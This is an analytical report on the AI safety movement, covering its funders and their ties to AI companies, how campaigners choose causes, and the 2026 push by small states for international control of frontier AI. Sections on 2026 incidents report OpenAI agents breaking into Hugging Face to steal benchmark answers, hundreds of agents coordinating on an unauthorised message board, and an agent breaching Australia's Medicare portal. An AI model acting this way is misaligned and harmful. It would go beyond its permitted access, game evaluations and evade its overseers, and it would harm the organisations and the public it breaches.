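| Vitalik Buterin | The cryptocurrency Ethereum | One gift to the Future of Life Institute in 2021, which raised about $500 million | No role at the institute |
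| Jaan Tallinn | Skype | About $35 million in 2025 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021 |
| Anthropic | Its own funds | $40 million to Public First Action in 2026 | Is one |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | Anthropic shares | A promise of 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price set in November 2026 | Run the company |
| OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI shares | Assets of about $130 billion | Controls OpenAI |

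The totals for Coefficient Giving overstate what campaigners receive, because they also cover technical research, security and training people for the field. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute.

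The newest money comes from AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation is now the largest nonprofit in the United States, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that, besides the co-founders' promise, Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Not all of this money will go to AI safety.

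### Dependence on a few donors

Buterin is close to being the Future of Life Institute's only donor. He gave it Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, worth $665.8 million on paper according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles nonprofits. In 2023 the institute's income was $624,714, of which one person gave $600,000 (96%). Buterin's gift covered most of that year's deficit. In 2025 the institute spent $46.2 million, more than half of it on grants to other organisations, and again did little fundraising.

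Future of Life Institute's *Finances* states that the gift came without conditions and that Buterin has no say in the institute's decisions. Buterin's complaints support this. He expected the institute to get $10–25 million for the tokens, and has said he is no longer closely aligned with it because it moved from a broad agenda on existential risks to cultural and political advocacy on AI (BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*). The institute continued that advocacy despite his objections. He does not control it, and nobody else does either, because it has no members who could stop paying dues.

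Groups that must renew their grants are more exposed to their funders' influence. Open Philanthropy gave $1.17 million to the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, according to Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum*. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* records that Open Philanthropy also gave $11.5 million over two years to a Washington think tank. A group in that position may avoid conclusions its funder would dislike, even if no one asks it to.

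Relying on a few donors is also risky. In 2022 the Center for AI Safety received $6.5 million from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Lawyers for the bankrupt exchange went to court to find out what had happened to the money.

### Ties to AI companies

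Some of the industry ties are close. Open Philanthropy, co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in 2025. Tallinn, who led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, sits on the board of the Future of Life Institute, which advocates a ban on AI systems that Anthropic may eventually build.

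Crozier argued in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (September 2026) that such connections undermine the groups' claim to independence. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) went further and compared outside evaluators such as METR to the people who policed disinformation on social media. It also complained that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders, which has no bearing on whether METR tests models properly.

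Some of these groups still criticize Anthropic, which suggests that the ties did not buy their loyalty. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, reports that Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said he had no strong hopes that the trust meant to keep Anthropic to its mission would work once the company was public. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. This evidence is incomplete, because nobody can count the criticisms that a grantee decided not to publish.

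In August 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time staff that was supporting SB 53, the bill that became California's frontier AI law. OpenAI suspected that Musk, who owns another AI company, was backing Encode. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, reports that there were two subpoenas, one addressed to Encode and the other to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's to his home as he sat down to dinner.

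Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas routine. He said Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments without fully disclosing its funding, and OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. Kwon also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only suggested ways to fit it to other standards, according to The Decoder. He was replying to a post in which Calvin said Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to its staff. Encode was indirectly linked to Musk through money it had received from the Future of Life Institute, where he is an adviser, according to MEXC.

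Kwon published the nine requests so that people could judge for themselves. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, a very hostile account, reprints them. Most concern Musk, but one covers every source of Encode's funding and another covers "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which had taken no part in the Musk case, received a similar demand for everything it had on OpenAI's restructuring. Kwon said the lawyers would normally have negotiated such broad wording down.

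OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask whether Musk funded Encode, but it didn't need Encode's correspondence with legislators to find out. Encode objected and withheld its private communications, and the period for gathering evidence ended with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered. Proof that Musk had paid Encode would have given legislators a reason to be wary of Encode's claims about OpenAI, but it would not have made SB 53 a worse bill.

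### Staff in government

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises the findings. Three senators leading the Senate's work on AI each had one of these fellows, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI developers. Blumenthal's fellow had come directly from OpenAI. The arrangement was legal because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay people who work temporarily in government.

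The Horizon Institute for Public Service ran the main fellowship programme. Its early funding included $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and $11.8 million from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, argued that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest (Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*).

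Open Philanthropy replied that it took no active part in selecting, training or placing the fellows. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, Horizon argues that lawmakers lack technical expertise and had already fallen behind on social media. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written for potential donors, reports that everyone who had completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. Supporters count this as a success, though critics can also cite it as evidence of lasting influence.

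It is harder to show whether the fellows changed policy. Blumenthal's licensing plan never became law, and Congress has still not passed a frontier AI law. RAND, a research organisation that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, is a better example of influence. Its president, Jason Matheny, told staff that October that RAND's analysis had informed new export controls and a coming executive action on AI. Officials could compare that analysis with other advice, though they would have needed to know who paid for it.

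Politico had published a similar story about London a month earlier, pointing to effective altruists in and around Rishi Sunak's AI taskforce. Two of the taskforce's first partners, the Center for AI Safety and the team that became METR, had links to Open Philanthropy funding. The charge of unelected influence is weaker in the British case, because an elected government had chosen its advisers and the state paid the taskforce's own staff.

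### Do the campaigns serve incumbents?

Anthropic openly pays for advocacy of rules on its own industry. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards and has its own political committees. By the end of June the group had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so Anthropic had supplied at most a quarter. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July. Sledge found that Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the wider Public First network. In April the company also set up a committee through which employees can each give up to $5,000 a year (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026)).

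Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented Anthropic's February gift to Public First Action as election money. A week later the group's Democratic arm spent $450,000 to support Alex Bores in New York, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Anthropic (2026) said in July that neither of its gifts could be used to influence elections. Even with that restriction, if the group would have paid for public education anyway, Anthropic's money freed other donors' money for candidates.

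In February Anthropic (2026) had also answered the charge of self-interest, saying that effective regulation would mean more scrutiny for companies like itself and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. By July it wanted governments to be able to slow or block dangerous releases, including its own.

This is a fair answer on testing, although a company that already tests its models extensively would comply with such a law more cheaply than its rivals. It is less convincing on tighter chip export controls and action against distillation (training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers), which Anthropic also supports. These two policies may well protect national security, but they would also protect Anthropic from competitors.

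Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats political spending by both sides of the industry as one problem. It lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Andreessen, Horowitz and others as donors of more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms. Anthropic and Andreessen wanted opposite laws, but the watchdog objects that wealthy insiders on both sides drown out everyone else.

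### Who defined the problem

Researchers who study the harm AI already does argue that a small, wealthy and unrepresentative group decided which dangers count as AI safety. This criticism would apply even if every donor were impartial. In a 2024 article, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced both the effort to build human-level AI and the fear of it to the same cluster of movements. Gebru and Torres wanted engineers to build systems with a defined purpose instead, because nobody can test a machine meant to do everything.

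Greenwood's *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (2026) makes a similar point by comparison with drone regulation. Regulators paid experienced aviation engineers to study collisions and falling debris, whereas AI donors, in Greenwood's caricature, are paying recent graduates to worry about superintelligent dogs that learn to fly drones. This is unfair to someone like Irving, but he too came from the small world of frontier AI, having worked at OpenAI and DeepMind.

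Critics also say that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made respondents more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Legislators have limited time, however, so work on extinction risk could still displace work on present harms. In Europe, the omnibus delayed the rules on uses such as hiring but not those on general-purpose models.

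Some campaigners have since tried to involve more people in defining the problem. The unions, churches and parents' groups behind the Pro-Human declaration have their own members and money. But the Future of Life Institute convened them, and Buterin's gift has funded most of the institute's work.

In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) asks whether the older movement deserves public trust at all, given the abusive experiments and race science that its community tolerated. That history is a reason to check its members' claims carefully, but it is not evidence of whether an AI agent will obey instructions, which evaluators can test.

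### What would repair trust

Disclosure would help most with groups like Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. The Campaign Legal Center wants stronger transparency rules and better enforcement of the rule that outside groups spend independently of candidates. OpenAI would have had less excuse to subpoena Encode if Encode had published a full list of its funders. But disclosure does not make a group less dependent on its funders, and critics drew much of their evidence about effective altruist money from grants that the donors had published themselves.

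Campaigners could address their dependence directly by finding more varied donors. The landmine campaign took much of its money from governments that supported a ban, such as Norway and Canada. Those governments answered to voters and did not stand to profit from the treaty, though critics could say that the campaign served their foreign policy. The Future of Life Institute refuses money from governments and AI companies to protect its independence. That leaves private fortunes, which increasingly consist of stock in AI companies.

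Recusal fits personal conflicts. Tallinn is one of the institute's five directors and takes part in its decisions under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others. The institute could announce that he recuses himself from anything involving its Safety Index, which grades Anthropic and its rivals. Redwood Research is a harder case. Its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood, and Moskovitz was an early investor in OpenAI's main rival. OpenAI has acknowledged that the attack happened, but readers still have to trust the investigators' account of why the agents did it.

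Recusal will become harder as Anthropic's new wealth reaches the field. In *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) objects to how much of that wealth belongs to effective altruists. A more specific problem is that a law slowing frontier AI could lower Anthropic's share price and so reduce the budgets of groups campaigning for that law. Donors could avoid this by selling their shares before they give, or by giving shares to charities that sell them at once. Many Anthropic employees cannot do either with most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

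## Why catastrophic AI harm is hard to campaign on, and what the 2026 incidents changed

Campaigners with money, access and a clean reputation can still fail because of the harm they chose to campaign against. In *Activists beyond Borders*, Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink found that international campaigns did best when they opposed legal inequality, as under apartheid, or bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially harm that a short, clear chain of causes linked to somebody campaigners could blame.

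Campaigners can sometimes shorten the causal chain between a harm and those they hold responsible themselves. In the 1970s, babies in poor countries were dying after their mothers mixed infant formula with dirty water. Poverty and bad plumbing contributed heavily, but activists traced the deaths to Nestlé's marketing and organised a boycott of the company.

### How causes get chosen

Some harms pass these tests but never get a big campaign. In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), Carpenter used surveys, focus groups and activists' websites to find out why. A few well-connected organisations act as gatekeepers, and smaller groups tend to follow their lead. The gatekeepers judge a proposed cause on its merits, but also on their ties to the people proposing it and its fit with their existing work.

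Human Rights Watch paid little attention to autonomous weapons for years, although norm entrepreneurs were lobbying it to act. Once it took the lead in 2012, other organisations readily joined it, as Carpenter recounts in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*. Those organisations chose to campaign against a weapon that did not yet exist rather than against depleted uranium munitions, which people were already blaming for illness in war zones.

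Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen think this account gives the gatekeepers too much power. In *'Targeting Lethal Weapons'* (2019), they traced careers and website links across six disarmament campaigns and found the same small group of professionals moving between NGOs, steering each towards causes that suited their expertise. New campaigns began when these people had time to spare and wanted to claim an issue before a rival did. This would explain why the campaign against killer robots started with no victims, no simple message and no government sponsor, while two other weapons campaigns were already under way.

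Neither account fits the groups that campaign on extinction. Technology fortunes paid for the platforms of the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, so they did not need approval from gatekeepers such as Human Rights Watch. But they also did not have to convince an experienced campaigner first that the public would respond.

### Three harms compared

| | Landmine injury | Attack by an autonomous weapon | Loss of control over a future AI system |
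|---|---|---|---|
| Who is hurt? | A particular person, often a farmer or a child | People at or near the target | Possibly everyone, but nobody yet |
| What can campaigners show? | The wound and the mine | Drone footage, which may look the same if a pilot was steering | Scenes from films, and graphs |
| What is the cause? | Someone laid a mine and the victim stepped on it | Software matched a person or object to a target description | Experts disagree about the cause and about whether it will happen |
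| Whom can they blame? | The army that laid the mine and whoever supplied it | A commander, an operator or a manufacturer | Several companies, and the governments that let them continue |
| What would a ban forbid? | Making, owning, transferring or using an object | Using a function that a software update can add | Training a system beyond a limit that nobody has agreed on |

In 1997, Tun Channareth, a Cambodian who had lost both legs to a mine, collected the landmine campaign's Nobel Peace Prize in Oslo. Campaigners against extinction from AI have no such witness, because the harm they warn about has not happened. They rely on experts instead, so their case depends on whether the audience trusts those experts.

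Experts also disagree about the cause. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an October review, found that current evidence makes loss of control only weakly plausible. It added that this does not refute the theory, because the dangerous behaviour might emerge only in systems more capable than any yet tested. The review concluded that the uncertainty justifies continued research and attention from regulators, which is a sensible position but a hard one to campaign on.

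The most serious obstacle may be the lack of a clear act to forbid. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but they have no similar way to tell whether a training run is forbidden.

### Bans made before a weapon spread

The ban on blinding lasers is the best evidence that a ban doesn't need victims. By the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers from a distance. Sweden had proposed a ban, and from 1989 the International Committee of the Red Cross brought experts together to study the injuries. In 1995 Human Rights Watch exposed American programmes, and a Chinese company was advertising a laser for sale. The US Defense Department dropped its opposition to a ban that September. In October, when hardly anyone had used such a laser in battle, members of the CCW, the forum that later took up autonomous weapons, banned lasers specifically designed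 to cause permanent blindness.

The lasers passed the other tests easily. Anyone can imagine going blind, doctors could describe the injury exactly, and the weapon caused it directly. Armies also gave up little under the ban. They kept the lasers they used for measuring distances and marking targets, even though these can blind people by accident. The superpowers likewise gave up little under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had stationed them there. Both had better ways of delivering a warhead.

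These cases show that campaigners need not wait for a disaster. They support narrower bans, such as one on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, better than they support a ban on superintelligence. Developers of superintelligence expect it to be enormously valuable, and nobody can describe the injury it would cause the way an eye surgeon can describe an eye injury.

### What experiments on persuasion found

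*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments, with 10,800 people, on whether extinction warnings distract people from present harms. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI causing a catastrophe. Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing.

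The catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effect on concern about present harms was inconsistent:

- In the first experiment, the rating of AI's capability to cause present harms rose by 0.18 points on a five-point scale.
- In the second, the rating of how much present harms would matter fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests.
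- In the third and largest, neither rating clearly changed.

Only one result therefore nearly supports critics who call the warnings a distraction. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

Reading about catastrophic risk can make people gloomier about AI without making them blame its developers. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a packet of articles on the subject and questioned them before and afterwards. They reported Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change in opinion with how well they fit no change, and so measure the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the change. The data favoured a shift towards a more negative view of AI's effect on society by about 147,000 to 1, and a drop in confidence in safety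 testing by 37 to 1. They favoured no change in views on whether developers are responsible for harm by about 3 to 1, and were inconclusive on loss of control.

The lower confidence in testing is awkward for campaigners, many of whom want governments to require more testing. The result on blame is less conclusive, because some of the scenarios were as minor as a restaurant chatbot giving the wrong opening hours. The researchers used the other 718 participants to test whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions, and found little or no immediate effect.

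Longer exposure to the arguments may shift views more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for halting AI development. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The attendees had chosen to come and there was no control group, so the results are weak evidence about the general public.

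Persuading people of a risk is also different from getting them to act on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four of 18 messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

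This method ranks messages against each other, so it cannot show that the extinction messages had no effect. The researchers work for advocacy and communications groups, one of which wants to mobilise the public on AI. They explain the results by saying that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and respond most to dangers they can connect with their own lives. The top-ranked theme also had a drawback, because people in focus groups often saw retraining, if AI threatened their jobs, as their own responsibility rather than a political matter.

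### Agreement is not priority

American polls from the autumn of 2026 found broad support for control over AI. In a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said AI was developing "too fast" (The Mining Journal, *AP-NORC poll*, 2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. But Quinnipiac's respondents worried much more about people using AI to harm others. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported another poll, from October, in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

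Poll results vary a good deal with wording. The Future of Life Institute said the majority in its 2025 poll wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI, whereas CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found between 59% and 78% support for oversight, depending on how the question described it. Support was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models, which is close to what Britain's AI institute does.

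Respondents could agree with all these proposals without giving anything up or choosing between them. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and eight in ten also wanted it to prioritise protecting workers.

Gallup's long-running question is a better measure of priority because people name the country's most important problem without being given a list. Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem* reports that in February 2026, 29% named government and 20% immigration, followed by the economy and inflation. In a 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, cited by Trippenbach and colleagues, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Politicians run little risk by ignoring a concern that ranks this low, even if many voters share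 it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that agents had broken into Hugging Face on their own to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. Early accounts suggested one or two agents were involved.

The evaluator METR later found that about 700 OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Ajeya Cotra of METR told Axios that the agents kept coordinating even after they found the answers.

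The direct victim was a company, whose chief executive, Clément Delangue, briefed the UN Security Council in September alongside Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Campaigners on loss of control had never before had a victim who could testify, although people are less moved by a hacked server than by someone who has lost a limb.

Campaigners and many researchers called the break-in a warning shot, and some researchers told Axios that better security alone would not prevent a repeat. But Yann LeCun and Britain's AI minister pointed to ordinary lapses in engineering and security. The break-in is good evidence that agents can work together against their operator's wishes, but much weaker evidence that a future system could overpower humanity, which would require far greater capabilities and the failure of many more defences.

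Outsiders also depended on OpenAI for the evidence. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated on its premises for six days. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) pointed out what the company had still not disclosed. For landmine campaigners, the Red Cross surgeons who treated the wounded were a more independent source.

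### The Medicare portal

In June, another OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The breach involved a service that almost every Australian uses, so people could more easily imagine themselves as victims. It also gave campaigners a specific act to forbid, because a government went about three months without being told. That delay is easy to establish, whereas experts can argue for years about why an agent misbehaves.

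### What campaigners did with the incidents

The political scientist Thomas Birkland found that disasters, which he studied as "focusing events", change policy mainly when organised groups are ready to use them. For example, Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade before the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, and it passed a law the next year. The oil itself killed no people, but television showed birds and otters covered in it.

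AI campaigners had their proposals ready too. METR cited the break-in and similar incidents at Anthropic when it asked companies to log such behaviour and let independent researchers investigate the worst cases. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute asked every country to require licences before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable, and halt recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The institute had already included criminal liability in its declaration that March, before any of these incidents. The October letter from 400 scientists also cited the summer's failures, and national leaders and the companies responded with declarations and reforms.

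Some evidence suggests that the story persuades people who hear it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which participants turned a dial to record their reactions to a script. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei, which worked fairly well on liberals but not on conservatives. The August script replaced the warnings with the Hugging Face story, and participants stopped dismissing catastrophic risk as fearmongering.

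Engagious gives no sample size or control group, and it also changed other parts of the script, so the improvement may not all be due to the break-in. Two other findings qualify the result. Most participants had never heard of the incident, weeks after it happened, and in the July round they had supported all six proposed policies, including a "kill switch" and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

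Nobody has shown that the incidents changed national opinion. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. But attitudes were already becoming more negative. A poll published in July and reported by Semafor found that nearly four in ten Americans thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that the share who felt angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, a period that also included job losses and lawsuits over teenagers' suicides. Support for control also had little room to grow, since 86% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents already wanted a guaranteed off switch in June.

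The incidents gave campaigners a company to blame, a victim and a sequence of events they can explain in a minute. But the break-in and the Medicare breach caused no known deaths, and there are no images like those of the oil spill. Aguirre asked how many people have to get hurt before governments act, which is an effective question but also draws attention to the lack of known casualties. The incidents also didn't settle whether extinction is likely. They are a much stronger argument for limits on careless testing and secrecy than for a ban on superintelligence. A law requiring companies to isolate the agents they test and report every escape immediately would address most of what went wrong in the summer of 2026, while leaving those companies free to keep building more capable systems.

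## Small and middle states take up frontier AI, 2025 to 2026

The incidents of 2026 also alarmed governments that have no authority over the companies responsible. Norway, for example, has no frontier developer of its own. On 16 September its prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, argued in NTB's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms manufacturers had said they were losing control of their products. Five days later, Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", an appeal to companies, other governments and the UN.

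### Why states without frontier companies want rules

A country without a leading AI company can still be harmed by such a company's mistakes, as Australia was when an OpenAI agent breached its Medicare portal. But it cannot inspect the developer or halt a training run, and a small country has too few customers to pressure a company by threatening to exclude it. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Torgeir Micaelsen, the digital minister, what an appeal would change. Micaelsen partly conceded the point, but replied that a few companies in a few countries control the research frontier, so diplomacy and cooperation are the only tools Norway has (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026), in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*).

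Small and middle states gain influence by organising others. In 2025 Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations that set up the UN's scientific panel on AI, and Singapore brought American, Chinese and other researchers together to agree on priorities for safety research. Austria had been doing similar organising on autonomous weapons for years.

The Call began with text messages. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) report in the *Wall Street Journal* article *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* that Støre texted the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, and got an answer within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." Carney was also discussing AI rules with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. Leaders and their aides told the *Journal* they thought the United States was reluctant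 to address the risks of a technology that was driving its economic growth.

These governments also want access to the technology, which can conflict with their desire to control it. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred all non-Americans from using Anthropic's most advanced models, citing an unspecified national security concern, and Anthropic had to suspend access for every customer. Carney responded that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Canada had already announced a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the big AI companies.

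That same month, at a private lunch during the G7 summit in Evian, France, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis proposed an American-led alliance to set AI rules. Canada agreed, but nothing binding came of it (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Within a few months, Canada had backed an American-led coalition, an alternative to American suppliers, and a call for international control. These aims are not strictly contradictory, but a government that fears losing access has a reason not to provoke Washington or the companies.

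### The Call of 21 September

The Call makes three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
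3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that can set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

It is odd to address the first demand to companies, since they can test their own models but only a government can make testing mandatory. The third is the most ambitious, but the Call asks states only to "explore" the institution and proposes no thresholds. Stubb went a little further in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), encouraging UN members to act so that such institutions would exist.

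The text that the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September has 22 names under it. Twenty-one are national leaders or ministers from 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The other is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. The countries are:

- in Europe, Norway, Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain;
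- elsewhere, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

Later counts differ. On 22 September, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number at 21 countries plus the Commission. On 24 September the Future of Life Institute reported 22 countries, probably because it counted every name as a country. A civil society statement of the same date mentions more than 27 heads of state and government. The original list had only 18, with foreign ministers representing Bahrain, Turkey and the Emirates. The Call stayed open for signature, so some leaders may have joined during the week.

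"Small and middle states" describes the signatories only loosely, since they include Germany, one of the world's largest economies. They are alike in that none is home to a frontier AI company. As Stanciuc noted, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. France's absence is the most surprising, given Macron's part in the discussions.

### The week at the UN

Støre and Stubb had timed the Call for the opening of the UN General Assembly. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, already counted uncontrolled AI, the climate crisis and the inequality crisis as existential risks. In his farewell address to world leaders on 22 September, he called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). Macron and Stubb pressed for stronger controls the same day, and Trump rejected any international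 scheme.

The Security Council met on 23 September to discuss AI, at France's urging. According to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026), Yoshua Bengio and Sam Altman were to speak first, followed by Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face by video. Bengio warned that AI could operate outside human control and that no country could contain this danger alone (The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026)). The meeting came amid a warning that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape control, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

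According to Aguirre's summary of their briefings, the three executives asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Swartz (2026) reports in *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks* that Altman and Amodei wanted governments to intervene and did not think companies could regulate themselves. This helped Støre and Stubb, whose Call cites the warnings of "leading scientists and executives", because a request for oversight is harder to dismiss as European resentment of American companies when two of those companies' chief executives make it too.

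The Council could not act on the request while the United States, which has a veto, opposed international controls. China called for shared global governance. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. That description leaves open what oversight of its own developers China would accept.

### From the Call to the Paris Declaration

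Seven weeks later, on 9 November, Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. They produced the Paris Declaration, also known as the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Unlike the September Call, it has companies among its signatories.

The list of signatories also changed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, including Bengio's LawZero, on the day of the meeting. The version that the Government of the Netherlands published the next day adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, for a total of nine governments. It omits the Japanese company Sakana AI, leaving nine companies, and all the civil society groups.

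| | Signed by 10 November | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone | The United States, China, India, Germany, the European Commission |
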